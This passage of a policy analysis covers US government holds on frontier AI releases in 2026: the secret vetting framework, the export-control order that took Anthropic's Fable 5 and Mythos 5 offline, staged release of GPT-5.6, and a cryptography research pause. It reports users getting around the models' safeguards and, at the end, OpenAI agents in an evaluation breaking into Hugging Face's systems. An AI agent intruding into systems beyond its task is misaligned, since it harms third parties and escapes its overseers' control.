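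One detail that did become public is the framework's exemption for open-weight models, which Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so the case for careful review beforehand is strongest for these models.

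The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy. The AI Action Plan promoted American open-weight models, but most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. Chinese developers are unlikely to show their models to the NSA, so a review would delay only their American competitors. The race argument may have shaped this rule, though the administration has made neither the document nor its reasons public.

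More than 25 organizations from the left and the right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports the coalition's argument that secrecy strengthens the largest labs, which have read the rules, while smaller and open-source developers have to guess at them. CBS News reported that the framework was still not public two days after news of the letter came out.

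The government has a decent case for keeping the benchmark secret. If it published the hacking tasks, developers would know what to train on or avoid, and attackers might get ideas. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. Publishing how long reviews take, who may become a trusted partner and what happens after a bad result would not help attackers.

### How voluntary is it?

Senator Bernie Sanders said the order was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, by contrast, called it a win for the "military-industrial complex" and for "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". He expects officials to use such open-ended orders to gain influence over other aspects of AI, including what models may say.

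The order's text supports Sanders. It contains no penalties, so it can't bind a company that wants to ignore it. Five major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so CSIS sees the order largely as an extension of existing practice to more agencies, which may not change how companies deal with the government in practice. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, described voluntary cooperation as the upper limit of this administration's policy.

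Thierer's argument is based on how governments behave when they want something. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the result to Yicai as a system of "soft compliance", in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Events in June strongly supported this view. The Cato Institute (2026) pointed to the export-control order that followed Anthropic's wider release of its models. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request.

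Neither action relied on the June order, because Commerce already had its export powers and officials can ask a company for a favor without an executive order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that abandoning the draft order would leave the government to get access through back channels, on terms it set case by case. On that view, a published voluntary process would protect companies from arbitrary pressure. The process that emerged in August was not published, so it offers much less of that protection.

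The order also gives companies a reason to want participation to be mandatory. A lab that submits its model for 30 days loses sales to one that doesn't, so a fully voluntary framework would penalize the most cooperative companies. To keep those companies in the framework, officials have to make sure their competitors take part too, and without a law they can do that only through the kind of informal pressure that Thierer objects to.

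## The export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to let foreigners use its two newest AI models. Anthropic shut both models down for every customer that night. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement for new models, but the administration now got much the same effect from export law.

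### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners, on Tuesday, June 9. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stricter safeguards, and Anthropic redirected Fable 5 users' requests about hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. About 200 firms had access to Mythos by then (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

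Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes its main demand that, "until further notice", Anthropic apply for a license before sending either model abroad or providing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain what had prompted the order. Officials worried that people had found a way around the models' safeguards. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

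Talks began within days, when Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown later negotiated with Lutnick in person. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered foreigners employed by those organizations and by Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

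| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Anyone | Approved partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | More than 100 listed US organizations |
| From July 1 | Anyone, with stricter safeguards | The listed organizations, with others to follow |

The public therefore had Fable 5 for three days and then lost it for almost 19. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 more slowly than it legally had to. After June 30 it no longer needed a license to give the model to anyone, but it was still coordinating with the government over when its other American and foreign partners would get access, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Part of the hold, which had been mandatory, was now closer to a government request.

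### How the letter worked

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over "dual-use" exports, which are civilian products that also have military uses. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, applies the act through a set of rules called the Export Administration Regulations. BIS ordinarily publishes a proposal and takes public comments before adding a product to those rules.

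BIS can avoid that process by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a named item. The requirement begins when the letter arrives, and BIS doesn't publish these letters. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step toward public restrictions.

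Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client note, identifies the two legal grounds that Lutnick gave. One is a section of the act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. For these grounds to cover Anthropic's customers, four things had to be true:

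1. The model is an item that the export rules cover.
2. There is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will get it.
3. Letting a foreigner use the model counts as exporting it.
4. The risk is serious enough to justify requiring a license for every foreigner, and not only for people linked to those services.

The third depends partly on the idea of a "deemed export". If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a French colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as sending the technology to France. American citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign, but people on work visas do.

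Suppose a bank in Ohio has 5,000 employees using Fable 5, and 40 of them are on work visas. Anthropic can see the bank's account but can't tell which employees are foreign citizens. If any of the 40 types a question, Anthropic has made an unlicensed export under Lutnick's reading of the law. It can avoid this only by closing the whole account. Anthropic had the same problem with hundreds of millions of users.

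The first and fourth points were new. The rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick never identified an item that anyone needed these models to develop, produce or use. President Biden's administration had put models' parameters on the control list in January 2025, but BIS abandoned that rule in May. The danger came from a few countries' intelligence services, but the license requirement applied to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds so broadly.

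### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Lawyers disagreed most about the third point. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, published by Lawfare, that the legal authority was plausible and the facts were unclear. The law fits a model's parameters best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But the parameters stay on Anthropic's servers and never reach customers. Controlling the parameters would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it might need to fix the safeguards.

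Rozenshtein suggests that export controls could apply to customers' use of the model through what it writes. If Mythos 5 produces a working exploit for someone abroad, that reply may itself be controlled technology, because it is information needed to use a cyberweapon. Commerce could then defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't be trusted to block such replies. The legal question would then depend on how good the safeguards were, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein also doubts that using a model remotely is itself an export.

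*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay written after Bloomberg published the letter, is more skeptical. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Fable 5 users get answers to their questions without seeing the model's parameters, design or source code, and the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. It also rejects the argument about replies, because Lutnick restricted the models without naming particular outputs, and users have at most potential access to replies the model hasn't written yet.

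Commerce's best argument is probably that a foreign lab may eventually get the technology through distillation, which means training on a model's answers. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. A programmer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still excludes that version. This is a fair reading of the existing rules, but it is less reassuring about the danger, because Anthropic itself has warned that labs such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities through distillation.

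BIS's past statements also count against Lutnick. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. Together with the opinions, the bill suggests that most people in Washington thought BIS lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has.

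The government had no obviously better law to use. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's replies. Harvard Law Review found that no single set of rules directly supported the order.

Just Security's analysis agrees with Rozenshtein that the tool was familiar, and with the Harvard essay that this use of it was unfamiliar. On the evidence so far, Lutnick had a good claim to control the models' parameters but a weak one to control what customers typed into a website. No court has ruled on either claim. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer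 Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's lawyers.

Anthropic obeyed the order immediately. The first reported lawsuit came 11 days later, and the order ended before a judge could consider it. An order with a doubtful legal basis can therefore work for a few weeks, but the government would have to win in court to keep one in place until hospitals had patched their systems.

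### Why Anthropic objected

The two sides gave different accounts of how the order came about. David Sacks, who had helped delay the June order, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials the weakness. In his account, which Rozenshtein quotes, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

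Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem and believed the order was a misunderstanding. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could do everything described in the report that had alarmed officials. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but R Street Institute also objected that the government had left comparable American models alone.

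Whether this is a good defense depends on what the government is trying to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, distinguishes two approaches. In the first, officials ask whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do. In the second, they act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's argument works under the first approach but is irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks the second is more defensible than critics admit, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late. The second is also easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every other model in the world can do. But nearly every frontier model has some dangerous ability, so the government could use this approach to restrict almost any of them.

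Anthropic similarly argued that no developer could prevent every bypass, and that recalling models over one narrow finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This objection is strong if the finding was as narrow as Anthropic described, but officials have never published their own account of the finding.

In the same statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay earlier that month, with outside assessment of the risks and protection against political favoritism. When the models returned, Anthropic asked again for strong regulation that would apply equally to every frontier developer. The position is partly self-interested, since equal rules would also bind its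 competitors. Still, Anthropic wanted Congress to make such orders lawful just after one had taken its best product offline, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the industry would never accept them.

### The price of getting the models back

According to a letter seen by Reuters and summarized in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

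Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often, including some routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, testers at CAISI found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. For future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company promised earlier access for government testers, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for government research.

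Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Lutnick announced Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is striking because the administration had disclaimed preclearance four weeks earlier. R Street argued that the order amounted to compulsory preclearance, with even less process than the voluntary scheme. This is accurate for Fable 5 from June 12 to June 30, when the model couldn't return without official permission. It doesn't describe the whole industry, because no other developer had received an order to wait for approval.

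### Questions from Congress

On June 18 four House members, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick 12 questions. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), which Liccardo's office published, they asked whether other models had the same ability and whether Commerce had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily. They also asked who would decide when the public got the model back, and by what criteria. The 2018 act requires public notice and consultation between agencies before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control, and the members asked whether it had done either.

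The four members were worried about American competitiveness. They wanted evidence, criteria and a process that other developers could rely on, but they didn't argue that the government should never restrict a model. Sacks and Trump, by contrast, had objected in May to slowing releases at all.

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, answered some of these questions on July 14 at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on his budget. His prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), doesn't mention Anthropic, but committee members raised the subject. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their approval.

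Kessler denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had caused the order and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI. That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI thought highly of the original safeguards, though the testers may have reached that view only after the shutdown.

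Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next lab cooperate with a voluntary framework. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the path in the June order. The order contains no penalty for staying out, so the one Kessler described comes from a different law. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also described the restrictions as a step toward objective standards for the whole government. But at the same hearing he doubted that more regulation means more national security.

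### What kind of hold it was

This was a mandated hold, because a government department made the decision and Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed. It was also a recall, because the public already had Fable 5. Lutnick's order legally excluded only foreigners but in practice shut out everyone, including the companies that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws. Axios reported that the loss of access had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. From June 26 the hold was selective and looked much more like the early access for trusted partners that the June order describes.

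The concern was hacking, but the hold ended without any requirement that cyber defenses improve first. Lutnick's conditions covered Anthropic's safeguards and future conduct, and did not require software companies to issue patches or hospitals to install them.

The order also applied only to Anthropic, a company the administration disliked. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Some observers therefore suspected a grudge, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to place similar restrictions on comparable models. Two weeks later, though, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, without issuing a legal order, so they were evidently worried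 about more than one company.

### How far it counts against the thesis

The order shows that the race with China did not rule out every mandated hold. On May 21 Trump refused to sign a voluntary review because it might get in the way of the American lead. Twenty-two days later, with China's labs just as close behind, his commerce secretary forced the most powerful AI model on general sale offline with no end date. Officials were frightened by a particular model and acted in a way that would have been hard to predict from their speeches.

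Rivalry with China even helped to justify the hold. Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Semafor reported that officials were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company. That account is uncertain. Hoefer notes that an earlier report of a China-linked group gaining access had a single source, and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. But the legal reasoning doesn't depend on that account, because export law lets officials keep a model from foreigners for the same reason that the race framing gives.

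The same rivalry gave the government a reason to keep the hold short. European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own. R Street warned that foreign customers would learn to avoid American AI, the opposite of the AI Action Plan's goal. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry. When the Commerce Department partly lifted the controls, a spokesman presented its speed as an achievement, saying that "in just two weeks" it had worked to protect both security and America's lead in AI.

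The case is therefore much weaker evidence about a hold that lasts until cyber readiness. Officials could in principle have tried for one, because the license requirement had no expiry date and BIS could have argued that the risk from foreign hackers would remain unacceptable until American utilities and hospitals had patched their systems. There is no sign that anyone proposed this. Even if a court had accepted the argument, Anthropic could have escaped most of the hold by learning to verify nationality. Americans would then have had the model, and as R Street points out, nothing in the order stopped them from passing its answers to foreigners.

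No one had to defend the hold for long, either. After six days, members of Congress from both parties were already demanding explanations, and CyberScoop found skepticism and caution among the first people to respond. Anthropic produced a filter that satisfied Lutnick before those demands became a serious effort to overturn the order. If the filter had failed, officials would have had to choose between keeping the country's best public model offline for months and releasing it despite their fears. That would have been a much harder test of the thesis.

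## Government requests to stagger or withhold models

While Anthropic's two newest models were still offline, the government got OpenAI to delay the full release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on June 24, 2026, that the model would go to a small group of partners first because the government had asked for this, The Information reported. Reports of two more requests followed, one in September about British government testers and one in December about research into breaking encryption. No legal order has been reported for any of the three requests.

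### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

The June request came from the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

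OpenAI's own tests partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit writing while producing about a third as much text. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source base of Google's browser, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but never assembled a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below the "critical" level in its safety policy.

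The request was unusual in giving officials control over which customers got access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) quotes Altman telling staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". OpenAI sent officials names and they gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). When the preview began on June 26, about 20 companies had access. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected them to approve each customer.

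Accounts differ on how hard officials pushed. Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke with Altman on June 24 and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick called to warn Altman against a public release without the agencies' approval, even though OpenAI had already agreed to wait. Both may be describing the same call. Lutnick had signed the order against Anthropic 12 days earlier.

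During the preview, CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that OpenAI had the go-ahead (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). On July 9, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to everyone in ChatGPT and through its API (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here*, 2026), ending the requested hold after 13 days. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the weeks before the launch, according to Fortune (2026).

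A White House official objected to the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. The statement is legally correct and matches both the AI Action Plan and the June order, but it poorly describes what happened, since OpenAI had waited for officials' approval and then announced that it had received it.

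The hold was much too short to get many systems patched, at less than a third of the 43-day median for fixing flaws that attackers already use. Officials also seem to have been concerned with the model itself rather than with time for patching. Axios' source said they wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards, a condition like the one Anthropic met for Fable 5. The preview may still have given some defenders a head start, but OpenAI didn't publish the customer list, so outsiders can't tell how many customers maintain software that other people depend on. OpenAI complained that the process kept its best tools from "cyber defenders", among others.

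### The British testers

On September 24 Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appeared to be complying. It had not given the institute its new model Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organizations while it worked with the government to add others.

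A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Of the reasons officials gave in 2026 for restricting access to a model, this one comes closest to cyber readiness, because it concerns the computers a model could be used to attack. The talks over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 dealt instead with the models' safeguards.

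It's less clear that officials meant to wait until those computers were secure. According to the Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the companies were to wait for a US review whose purpose was security. Suppose government testers used Mythos 5.1 to discover 50 flaws in federal networks. If the hold was tied to the review, Anthropic could send the model to London once the testers finished, even with all 50 flaws still open. If it was tied to security, Anthropic would have to wait for the patches, and somebody would have to decide which systems counted and how secure they had to be. Officials haven't publicly set out any such requirements, so it seems more likely that the hold was tied to the review.

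The choice of whom to exclude also fits badly with the stated purpose. The British institute is an unlikely source of attacks on American hospitals. It is a government tester, leading labs had voluntarily given it access to models before release, and it had worked with CAISI on the Kimi K3 assessment two months earlier. Officials might have worried about a leak, or not wanted a foreign government, even a friendly one, to learn about weaknesses in American networks first. The official also gave a blunter reason, that these were American companies, and said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

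Delaying the British tests also creates a security risk. CAISI is small, while Bloomberg describes the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. A second team often finds ways around safeguards that the first team missed, and it is better to learn of them before release than three days after, as happened with Fable 5.

The request gives some support to the idea that an administration committed to acceleration can accept readiness as a reason for delay. But keeping a model from British testers costs the developer no sales and does not slow American research. Nobody had to weigh security against the American lead in AI, as they would have if a public release had been delayed for the same reason.

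### A pause in code-breaking research

Encryption protects messages and payments by relying on math problems too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. During 2026, AI models became good enough at math that they might be able to solve some of them. On December 3, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work in this area. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Google was also asked. Its sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November.

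This request concerned research and disclosure, and only indirectly models. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their discoveries while testing unreleased models, but the NSA reportedly wanted them to stop looking for weaknesses. A company could agree and still release its next model on schedule, provided the model wouldn't do such work for customers. Keeping every model private wouldn't remove the danger if the company continued the research, because a written proof can leak as easily as a model can.

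Disclosure matters more for weaknesses in encryption than for ordinary software flaws. A maintainer can fix a browser bug with a patch, but if the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, everyone who uses it has to switch to another method, which can take years. Publishing the weakness before then would help attackers read whatever the old method still protected. So there is a case for withholding the mathematical finding until users have switched.

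In their joint statement of December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic accepted this case for secrecy. They wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly, restricted access to them, and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They planned to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption standards, which don't share the weaknesses, in the first half of 2027.

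The companies did not mention a pause. They defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A company could hold that view and still pause at the NSA's request. The companies had also consulted officials about what to disclose, so their silence is weak evidence that there was no pause. They did promise safeguards to keep even their internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If strict enough, these safeguards could limit much of the same research without anyone calling it a pause.

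The evidence for the request is fairly good, but nearly all of it comes from unnamed sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the administration had asked the labs to pause, but said it was unclear whether all of them had paused. Altman came close to confirming the government's role on a podcast. According to Geo News, he called research on encryption "a little bit of special case" in which the government was right to decide who sees what and when.

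Rivalry with China gave reasons both for and against the pause. VandeHei reported a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the labs' work and use it to crack encryption, which is a reason not to do the work at all. But a source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. That would be about two thirds of the lead if Anthropic had stopped everything, but it had paused one line of research, so its general lead must have shrunk by far less. It could still have lost its entire lead in cryptography.

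The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would carry on and "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". This is a convincing argument against a permanent restriction, but a temporary one could still help if foreign labs needed several months to catch up and operators used those months to replace their encryption. Another concern is that the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, is reportedly considering rules that would give it the first look at any significant finding. If the agency learned of a weakness before anyone else, it could use it for spying and would then have a motive to delay the fix.

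### Why companies agree

OpenAI said it accepted the June request because it believed a limited preview was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That reasoning compares possible delays, which can be roughly estimated. Agreeing delayed the broader release by 13 days. If OpenAI expected a binding order to keep GPT-5.6 offline for 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was, refusing would have saved time on average only if it put the chance of an order below 13/19, or roughly 68%. The case for agreeing was even stronger because OpenAI could serve about 20 customers during the preview, while Anthropic at first could serve none and faced criminal penalties.

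The threat was credible because officials had just carried it out. According to a source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, officials told Anthropic at 1 p.m. on June 12 to withdraw its models, and the binding letter followed within hours. The same source said Anthropic had finished testing with the government and received approval to deploy Fable 5 before the model launched. Other companies could conclude that passing the tests was not enough, and that it was worth keeping officials content through launch and afterward.

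Fear of an order can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic lost its models. It also shared some of the government's concern, writing in its June post that it was phasing the release partly because no benchmark can capture every way people might use a model. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April without being asked. A company that is already inclined to delay or withhold a model needs little pressure to do so, and we can't tell from reports of a successful request how much pressure there was.

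Government business is another likely motive. Dawn recounts that earlier in the year Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. That dispute wasn't about release dates, but it showed other labs that they could be blacklisted for refusing this administration. Officials wouldn't have needed to mention contracts for OpenAI to see that risk, and nobody has reported that they did.

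Companies also have a reputational reason to cooperate, since it lets them share the blame if something goes wrong. If hackers used GPT-5.6 to shut down a hospital, OpenAI would be much worse off having ignored a White House warning than having followed one. Officials have also begun to treat cooperation as something the companies already promised. After the encryption findings became public, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said it was critical for the companies to act responsibly "as they committed" in a September accord with the White House, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

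These motives are strongest when the requested delay is short. If officials had asked OpenAI to wait a year for hospitals to replace their old devices, OpenAI would have done better to refuse, even if an order was certain to follow, unless it expected the order to last for most of that year. An order that long would probably have had to survive a lawsuit. Informal pressure can therefore delay a release by weeks, but it depends on the government's power to order a delay, which may not extend to years.

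### Quick decisions without rules

Requests suited the government in the summer of 2026 because it had no working alternative. The June order gave agencies until August to design a framework for voluntary access of up to 30 days, but GPT-5.6 was ready in June. With a request, officials could start from one model's test results, clear 20 customers, consider more the next week, and drop the arrangement when they were satisfied. A licensing statute would have needed definitions, an agency and an appeals process before it could delay a release, and by then the model that had worried officials would have been obsolete.

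Informal requests are fast, but they are also hard to challenge. Officials published no criteria for approving customers, so a security firm left off OpenAI's list couldn't show that it met them. The firm also had no way to appeal, and there was no order it could ask a judge to cancel. OpenAI objected more mildly, saying it didn't want this process to become the "long-term default" and asking for a repeatable one. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules" since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime", but he was criticizing the reuse of existing legal powers, which describes the order against Anthropic better than the request to OpenAI.

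It is nearly impossible to check whether companies get equal treatment. OpenAI could send engineers to Washington for two weeks, and its chief executive could talk to two cabinet secretaries. A start-up with its first frontier model might wait longer because it could do neither. But the June request made the government look more even-handed than it had two weeks earlier, when only Anthropic was restricted. Axios read the request as a sign that officials were no longer singling Anthropic out.

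There may also have been more requests than the public record shows. VandeHei reported that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than people know and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approved of it. He didn't name the models or explain what "rejected" meant, so the claim could describe anything from firm vetoes to developers fixing a problem that testers had pointed out.

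If he is right, the political damage from a hold depends partly on whether anyone hears about it. In May, Trump canceled a public signing over a voluntary review that might slow American companies. Officials' requests in the following months did slow them, in GPT-5.6's case ten days after a strong new Chinese model had come out, though officials insisted that companies were free to decide. Opponents can't campaign against a secret request until it leaks. The encryption talks stayed secret for months, by VandeHei's account, but within days of the first reports AI researchers and cryptographers were complaining to the press about the pause.

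## Congress, the states and the White House accord

The government held back AI models in 2026 without relying on any law written for AI. The Commerce Department used its power over exports to force Anthropic's models offline, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at officials' request. Some members of Congress had wanted a statute for such cases since 2025. By December 2026 they had drafted several bills that would let the government block a release, but Congress had passed none.

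### Testing before sale

On September 29, 2025, two months after the AI Action Plan, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would have required the Department of Energy to set up a testing program for the most advanced AI systems. According to Legisletter's unofficial summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the department would have had 90 days to set up the program, and developers that didn't comply would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day.

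Accounts differ on how strict the bill was. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described preclearance, reporting that a developer could not deploy a model commercially until it met the bill's safety criteria. Hawley's announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), describes a milder requirement that developers give the department information about a product before deploying it. Under that requirement, a developer could still release a model that had failed every test. The fines for noncompliance are consistent with both accounts. Even the milder version would have gone further than Biden's 2023 order, which let a company release a model before its reports were due.

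The White House was already warning that regulation could hurt the United States in its competition with China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who shares that concern. The bill stalled there, though most bills die in committee. A year later Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

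### The July break-ins

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, disclosed that an intruder had got into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) were responsible. The agents were taking part in an evaluation for which OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Reuters later reported that a customer of the technology company Modal had also been a victim.

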